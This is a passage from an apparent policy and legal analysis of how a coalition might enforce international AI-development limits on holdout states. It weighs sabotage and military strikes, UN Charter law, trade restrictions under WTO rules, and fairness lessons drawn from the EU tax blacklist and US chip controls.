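Poor intelligence would also lead to attacks on harmless sites. Suppose a coalition suspects 100 data centres, of which two contain a forbidden project. Its intelligence services detect 90% of forbidden projects but also wrongly flag 5% of harmless sites. On average, they would flag 1.8 forbidden projects and 4.9 harmless sites, so nearly three quarters of the attacks would hit the wrong target.

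Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival which refuses transparency and fortifies its data centres has shown its intentions. But the rival may only be protecting its secrets, or may fear that inspectors will help someone choose targets.

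### Delay, concealment and escalation

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, since developers can usually return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed that share of a laboratory's chips, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and both kept advancing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a project, because the rival has to divert money from research to protection.

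A government that expects sabotage has a reason to bury its data centres, spread them out or keep them secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to fortify their projects in ways that look like an escalation. But Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict. Their advice suits a country that fears attack, but a determined holdout that followed it would be harder to stop.

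Between nuclear powers, even a limited attack could lead to a much larger war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides might expect to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might also be quicker to use it in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. This is a good reply to critics who would let the race continue, but a much weaker one to critics who want to reduce the fear behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, explores how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them.

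Whether an attack is worth the risk depends mostly on how dangerous the project is. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a strike would halve its probability, but the strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion, for an expected loss of 100 million lives. The strike is then expected to save more lives than it takes if the chance of catastrophe is above 2.5%. If only 27% of the sites attacked are real targets, as in the data-centre example, that threshold rises to about 9%.

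Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. But that estimate covers all future AI, and any single project is presumably much less likely to cause extinction. The risk of nuclear war would be far below 5% for a strike on a small holdout with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so such a strike is easier to justify.

### Iraq after 1981

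Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. France had supplied the reactor, and the IAEA was inspecting the site. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs.

Historians still disagree about whether the raid helped. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for a 2011 study, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that Iraq had no firm weapons plan at the time. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors missed even though they kept visiting Iraq's declared sites. Braut-Hegghammer judged that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

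Hal Brands and David Palkki, writing the same year, found evidence in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had wanted a bomb since the late 1970s to support a war against Israel. On their evidence, Begin's fear was reasonable. In 1991 US defense secretary Dick Cheney thanked the Israeli general David Ivry for the raid, saying it had made the American job in the Gulf War "much easier".

Both accounts could be partly right, because the raid removed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a stronger reason to take another. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. Countries do not always resume their efforts after an attack. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

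### Iran since June 2025

The June 2025 attacks did far more damage. According to Reuters, they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the one it had just declared at Isfahan. Officials disagreed about how long the attacks had set Iran back. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated", an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

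Inspectors also lost most of their view of the programme because of the attacks. Before June 2025 they regularly visited the main enrichment plants. In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know whether the Isfahan plant contains nuclear material.

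Grossi told the Security Council in October that giving inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency replied in November that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran still has the obligation, but it also has an obvious reason not to show foreigners where its remaining equipment is.

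One campaign was not enough either. Another war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. We can't tell how far Iran would have got without these attacks. They have probably delayed any bomb, but they have also made it much harder to know how long the delay will last.

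An AI holdout could recover from an attack more easily than a nuclear one. A country that loses its centrifuges needs roughly the same number to enrich as much uranium as before, whereas a laboratory that loses its chips can replace them with fewer as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a holdout that lost 30,000 chips could match the destroyed facility three years later with about 1,100, few enough that outsiders might not find them.

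### Force as a pretext

A government could also use AI as an excuse for a war it wants for other reasons. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq largely by claiming that it had weapons programmes, which it no longer had. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya only to protect civilians, but NATO helped to overthrow the government. Russia and China, which had abstained from the vote, complained that NATO had far exceeded that authorisation.

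Scher and colleagues would ban regime change, which addresses this worry in theory. But they define an attempt to build superintelligence so broadly that an attacker would only have to show that a training run was too large, not that anyone meant to build something catastrophic.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans using or threatening force against another state. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This matters for mutual deterrence, which depends on threats. Cyber sabotage can also count as force if it destroys equipment. Milder interference might not, but it could still violate the other country's sovereignty.

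Article 51 is one of two main exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force. It preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read this literally. Others accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, often citing an American diplomatic letter from the 1840s that limited self-defence to cases where the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A UN panel took a similar view in 2004 but said governments should bring more distant threats to the Security Council.

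Under a looser reading of self-defence law, the legality of striking first depends on whether the defender would have another chance to act. Britain's attorney general listed this as one of several factors in 2017. Other governments worry that this reading could justify attacking almost any rival that was growing stronger.

Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel and the United States made the same claim when they struck Iran in 2025. Many international lawyers rejected it because they saw no sign that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon it had not yet built. The Council passed no resolution condemning those strikes, but the United States could have vetoed one.

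The other exception is authorisation by the Security Council, which can approve force once it has found a threat to peace. Approval requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

### Could an AI project meet these tests?

Training a model is not an armed attack. It might come close to meeting the test for an imminent attack if a government were about to use a finished system to disable another country's defences and that country had no other way to stop it. A training run just above 10^24 FLOP would not come close, because developers had already trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe.

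The law of self-defence fits an accident even less well, because it is about attacks. If a laboratory might lose control of its system, people abroad could be in terrible danger without any state planning to attack them. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 anyway, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require acting early. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, which may be right but is a prediction about future law.

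The coalition also could not create a right to attack outsiders by writing one into its own treaty. Members' promises not to treat protective actions as aggression would not bind a holdout, and under Article 103 the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. The draft agreement lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps before force, but does not require the Council's approval.

The UN Security Council could probably treat a dangerous AI project as a threat to peace, since it has done so for nuclear proliferation and an Ebola epidemic. Force would be easiest to justify if the holdout were small, inspectors had confirmed that it was running a forbidden project, other measures had failed, and the Council had approved a limited strike. The United States and China would both have to allow such a strike, and each could veto any resolution against itself.

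## Is it lawful and fair to press a country that has agreed to nothing?

A coalition can usually refuse to trade with a country that rejects its rules, even though the rules don't bind that country. The main legal limits are promises that coalition members have made to that country, above all in trade agreements. A lawful measure can still be unfair, and the EU's tax list is the clearest evidence of how that happens.

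### Refusing to trade with an outsider

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent" (FCDO, 1980). Article 35 adds that a treaty obligation binds an outsider only if the outsider accepts it expressly and in writing. If fifty governments sign a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a country that hasn't joined breaks no treaty by carrying one out. A treaty rule can eventually bind outsiders as customary law, but only once states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. Frontier AI rules are far from that point.

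The International Court of Justice (1986) applied similar reasoning to weapons in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The American government had complained about the size of Nicaragua's forces, and the court answered that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. The same would presumably apply to the size of a country's AI models.

The International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States leaves a coalition considerable freedom to apply economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and then stopped all trade with it. The court held that none of this broke the customary rule against interfering in another state's affairs, because a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised not to. The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 commercial treaty, and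 the court found that the embargo broke it.

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act "retorsion". The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. *Third-Party Countermeasures* (Hofer, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that a sanction is unlawful if it breaches an obligation the sanctioning state owes the target. Before acting, a coalition would therefore have to check every treaty between its members and the holdout. A new AI treaty would not cancel those treaties, because under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention an older treaty still governs dealings with a party that has not joined the newer one.

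A country that joins under economic pressure is bound by its signature. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by unlawful force or the threat of it. When governments negotiated the convention in the late 1960s, a group of developing countries wanted to include economic pressure but settled for a separate declaration condemning it. Governments still disagree about such pressure. *Rethinking economic sanctions in a shifting global order* (2025) describes how China, Russia and countries of the Global South reject sanctions without UN approval, whatever their purpose.

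### When a government may break its own promises

A government that wants to go further can lawfully suspend an obligation it owes to the holdout, as a "countermeasure", but only in response to an earlier breach of international law by the holdout. According to the International Law Commission, the injured government must first demand that the holdout comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. It must end once the holdout complies, because its purpose is to restore lawful behaviour, not to punish. If the holdout turns out to have committed no breach, the government that took the countermeasure has itself broken the law.

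These conditions rule out countermeasures against most holdouts, because a country that never accepted the AI rules can't have broken them. The conditions are a much better fit for a member that secretly trains a forbidden model.

A country that has agreed to no AI rules could still break existing international law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed 44 British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In July 2025 the court advised that all states must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to the climate, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. By analogy, a government that knew a local laboratory's AI agents were attacking foreign hospitals, and did nothing, would probably be breaking the law. It is much harder to argue that a government breaks the law just by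 letting a laboratory train an untested model, and no court has ruled on either case.

Even after a clear breach, only the injured state has a well-established right to take countermeasures. Some scholars think other states may also take them when the breach concerns everyone, but Hofer finds that too few governments have claimed this as a legal right for it to count as customary law. The EU's 2023 law against economic threats has the same problem. Jackson and Paddeu (2025) point out in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’* that all the EU's members would carry out the response, including those the threat had not injured. If AI agents from a holdout attacked one coalition member's hospitals, the other members would be legally safer if they limited themselves to retorsion.

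### Duties from the Security Council

Governments that join the UN agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can impose duties on a country that refuses a treaty. Its *Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids all states to support non-state groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to adopt and enforce laws against such groups. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that passing the resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty, and that the resolution did not authorise force. It predicts that the results will depend largely on the monitoring committee and on governments willing to support the work.

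An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every government to license private frontier developers. If it kept the resolution's focus on non-state actors, it would leave out laboratories that governments run. The existing resolution would cover a company that knowingly helped terrorists design a pathogen, but probably not one that carelessly released a model capable of giving that help.

A UN Security Council resolution is the quickest way to bind small holdouts, but the United States and China could each veto it. It also raises a fairness problem. During the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540, India and other governments objected that a council of fifteen countries was making law for the whole world.

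### An import ban under world trade law

Most of the countries likely to refuse the rules belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as do most of the likely coalition members. If a coalition member barred AI products from uncertified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, it would turn away both a chatbot that a company runs from a holdout country and a car that engineers there designed with an untested model.

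WTO rules on goods require a government to treat like products from all WTO members equally, and they forbid most import bans. Two cars with the same parts, uses and buyers are almost certainly like products, whatever software the engineers used, so the ban breaks the rules unless an exception applies. The chatbot falls under a separate agreement on services, which also requires equal treatment. A downloaded model is harder to classify because WTO members have never agreed whether such products are goods or services.

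The general exceptions let a government depart from these rules when it needs to protect human life or health, among other reasons. It has to show that the ban contributes to that aim and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. A ban on a chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen would have a good chance of meeting this test, but the car ban would probably fail it, because keeping out the car does little for safety beyond reducing demand for the untested model.

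A government must also apply the ban without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. In the US–Shrimp dispute, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but ruled against the way the United States had applied its ban.

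The Appellate Body objected that the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and others about four months. Governments that applied for certification had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal. The United States also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when they had been caught with turtle-safe nets.

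The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness. It also let in individual shipments caught with safe nets and tried to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001, when the Appellate Body ruled that the negotiations did not have to succeed.

Jurisdictional certification has the same weakness as the original shrimp ban, because it would exclude a model that had passed every test if its home country had no certificate. A coalition could fix this by testing the model itself, as the EU's AI Act allows. That would be legally safer but would put less pressure on the holdout's government. A reasonable but untested defense of certification is that developers keep updating their models, unlike finished shrimp, which don't change, and that only a regulator at home can watch the training.

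### The security exception

A government can also break trade rules to protect its "essential security interests" in a few situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs. The WTO panel disagreed, saying that it could decide whether an emergency existed and that ordinary political or economic differences would not be enough. But the panel found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was an emergency, and that the measures could plausibly protect Russia's security, so Russia won.

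The United States relied on the same WTO national security exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and lost in December 2022. It had argued that a worldwide glut of metal threatened its defence industry, but the panels held that the glut was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and said national security was not the WTO's business. It gave a similar answer that month when China complained about the US chip export controls, which also need an exception because WTO rules forbid most export bans.

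A holdout's lax testing rules would probably not count as an emergency by themselves. A coalition would have a better case if the holdout were training a powerful model for its army during a military crisis. Another exception covers measures that carry out UN duties to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution on AI would both bind the holdout and protect members' trade bans.

WTO members can also waive the rules for one another. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside its certification scheme. Waivers formally need the support of three quarters of members, but in practice members decide by consensus, so a holdout could try to block one for AI. Nobody has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions at the WTO, probably because nearly every country had joined.

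### Does a WTO ruling still matter?

A government that loses a WTO case is supposed to change its law. If it doesn't, the WTO can let the winner restrict trade by about as much as the winner has lost. For example, a holdout that loses $400 million a year in exports could put tariffs on the coalition member's goods that cost the member about $400 million a year.

Since December 2019, however, the WTO Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to this empty body, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023.

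Trade law still limits what a coalition of middle powers can do, because more than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and the UK, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. A Chinese complaint against an EU ban could therefore end in a binding decision and authorised retaliation, whereas the United States could block the same complaint against an American ban.

### Who ends up on a tax list?

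Before the EU published its first tax list in 2017, Lips and Cobham applied the EU's published criteria in *Paradise lost* (2017) and found that 60 jurisdictions outside the EU failed. They thought 41 of these belonged on the list, after excluding poorer countries that had failed only standards those countries had little part in writing. They also found that six countries then in the EU would fail: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the UK. The EU did not screen these six for its first list, because the list covers only non-members.

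Places with small economies were more likely to fail, but income per person made no difference. The United States had not joined the main international system for automatically exchanging bank account information. It still passed because, until 2019, a country had to meet only two of the three transparency tests, and the United States met the other two.

The finding about EU members is less certain than it sounds. All six failed only the criterion on fair taxation, and the EU doesn't publish some of the information it uses to assess that criterion. Lips and Cobham had to use their own measure instead, based on how each country taxes companies and how companies route ownership through it. EU officials might have reached different answers, but outsiders couldn't check.

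The current list looks much as the critics predicted. Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026) gives eight names as of October 2026: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. All except Russia are small islands or island groups. Three are territories of the United States, which the EU treats as compliant, and two are British territories. Palau became independent only in 1994 and Vanuatu in 1980.

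Alex Cobham, who heads the campaign group Tax Justice Network, repeated the charge in IFC Review's *Is the EU tax blacklist more political than technical?* By the group's own index, the places on the list accounted for less than 5% of the world's financial secrecy risk, while EU members accounted for 20%. In the same debate, the European Commission official Benjamin Angel called the list "objective and fair", saying that it targets loopholes, not countries, that its criteria are public and that it had led to reforms of over 130 harmful tax regimes.

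Angel's reply is partly convincing. Places that reform leave the list, so those that remain may account for little of the risk even if the list is working well. But this doesn't explain why the EU exempts its own members, or why it is more patient with some outsiders than with others. In February, the Council of the EU (2026) noted that Türkiye still did not exchange tax information automatically with one member state, and cited ten earlier sets of conclusions on this, going back to 2021. That state is Cyprus, which Türkiye does not recognise. Countries on the grey list generally have a year to finish their reforms, according to *Anatomy of the EU tax list* (Casano, 2026), but Türkiye was still on it in October 2026. By contrast, *The EU list of tax havens* (Ahairwe, Miyandazi and Bilal, 2021) reports that the EU moved Barbados from the grey list to the blacklist for missing its deadline.

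Casano's study looked closely at how 15 countries and territories responded. It concludes that the pressure falls hardest on developing countries with little political influence, which comply mainly out of fear and often do the minimum. It finds the complaint about double standards partly true and partly a matter of perception.

### Do AI rules lock in the leaders' advantage?

Leading states would write AI rules after their own companies had built the most powerful models. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could keep using models already trained above the limit, but a country without such a model could not train one. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh objected to a similar inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it "nuclear apartheid".

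Milder rules can favour the leaders too, because testing costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion and 20% for one with $100 million.

The main reply is that a holdout's lack of consent doesn't settle the matter, because its refusal also puts at risk people who never consented. If its AI laboratory helps someone release a pathogen, people in other countries will die without having had a say in that government's choice. Many of its own citizens may have had no say either, and they are likely to be the first to use whatever the laboratory builds.

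This is a good argument for controlling dangerous projects, but it applies to the leaders first, since they build most of the strongest models today. It doesn't justify denying a poor country the chips it needs for hospitals and schools.

How much a country loses from a freeze also depends on whether it would otherwise have caught up. China, which is a few months behind, would give up a real chance of leading. Kenya would probably have fallen further behind without a freeze, so it might lose little by accepting one, particularly if it gained access to shared computing power, like the regional pools that governments discussed in Barbados.

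### Eight tests for a coalition

The US–Shrimp ruling and the conditions for countermeasures suggest that a coalition using its power fairly should hear a country before penalising it, keep the penalty proportionate and lift it once the country complies. The criticism of the tax list suggests that a coalition should also follow its own rules, publish its criteria, let someone independent assess countries, help those that lack the means to comply and give outsiders a say in the rules.

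The table applies these tests to the EU tax list and to the American chip rule of November 2026. The chip rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China and other embargoed countries, not to spread safety standards, so a poor result mainly shows what a coalition would have to change before copying it.

| Test | EU tax list | American chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own rules | Partly: EU law covers much of the same ground, but the list never screens members | No: it limits foreign buyers, not American developers |
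| Published criteria | Mostly: part of the fair-taxation test relies on private information | Partly: the thresholds are public, but "higher risk" is an American judgement |
| Independent assessment | Partly: it uses OECD reviews, but EU finance ministers decide | No: the Commerce Department decides |
| A hearing | Partly: countries get letters with reasons, but no outside appeal | Partly: licence applicants can appeal within the department |
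| Help to comply | Some | None that would change a country's status |
| Proportionate measures | Mixed: listed places can also lose EU development finance | Mixed: ordinary buyers in five countries need licences too |
| A clear way off | Yes, with reviews twice a year | No safety reform would earn an exemption |
| A say in the rules | Little | None |

The EU tax list does best on procedure. Countries learn what they must change, and the European Commission (2025) offers them technical help. But Ahairwe and colleagues report that Morocco had to wait about five months to leave the grey list after meeting its commitments, because the EU updates the list only twice a year. They also report that Belgium, Denmark, France and Poland planned to deny pandemic aid to companies with links to blacklisted places, which would have hurt firms with no control over those places' tax laws.

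Casano recommends that an outside body, similar to an ombudsman or a specialised court, hear appeals. Casano would also stop blacklisting developing countries, and would give them more time and a chance to show that a reform would damage their economies. An AI coalition could follow most of this advice for paperwork similar to tax reporting, but it could hardly give a country extra years to test a model that might already be dangerous. It could send its own evaluators in the meantime, and penalise the country only if it refused them.

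The chip rule fails most of the tests because the United States alone decides whom to trust. The rule restricted Singapore even though Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration. A coalition could use the same licensing system more fairly by publishing a safety standard, applying it to American and Chinese developers alike, and granting licences to buyers in any country that met it.

The EU's airline list would do better than either, mainly because the countries whose airlines it bans had already accepted the standards it enforces. A coalition could come closer to that position by inviting likely holdouts to help write the rules. This would also help its case at the WTO, where the United States lost the shrimp dispute partly because it had not seriously negotiated with the countries whose shrimp it banned.
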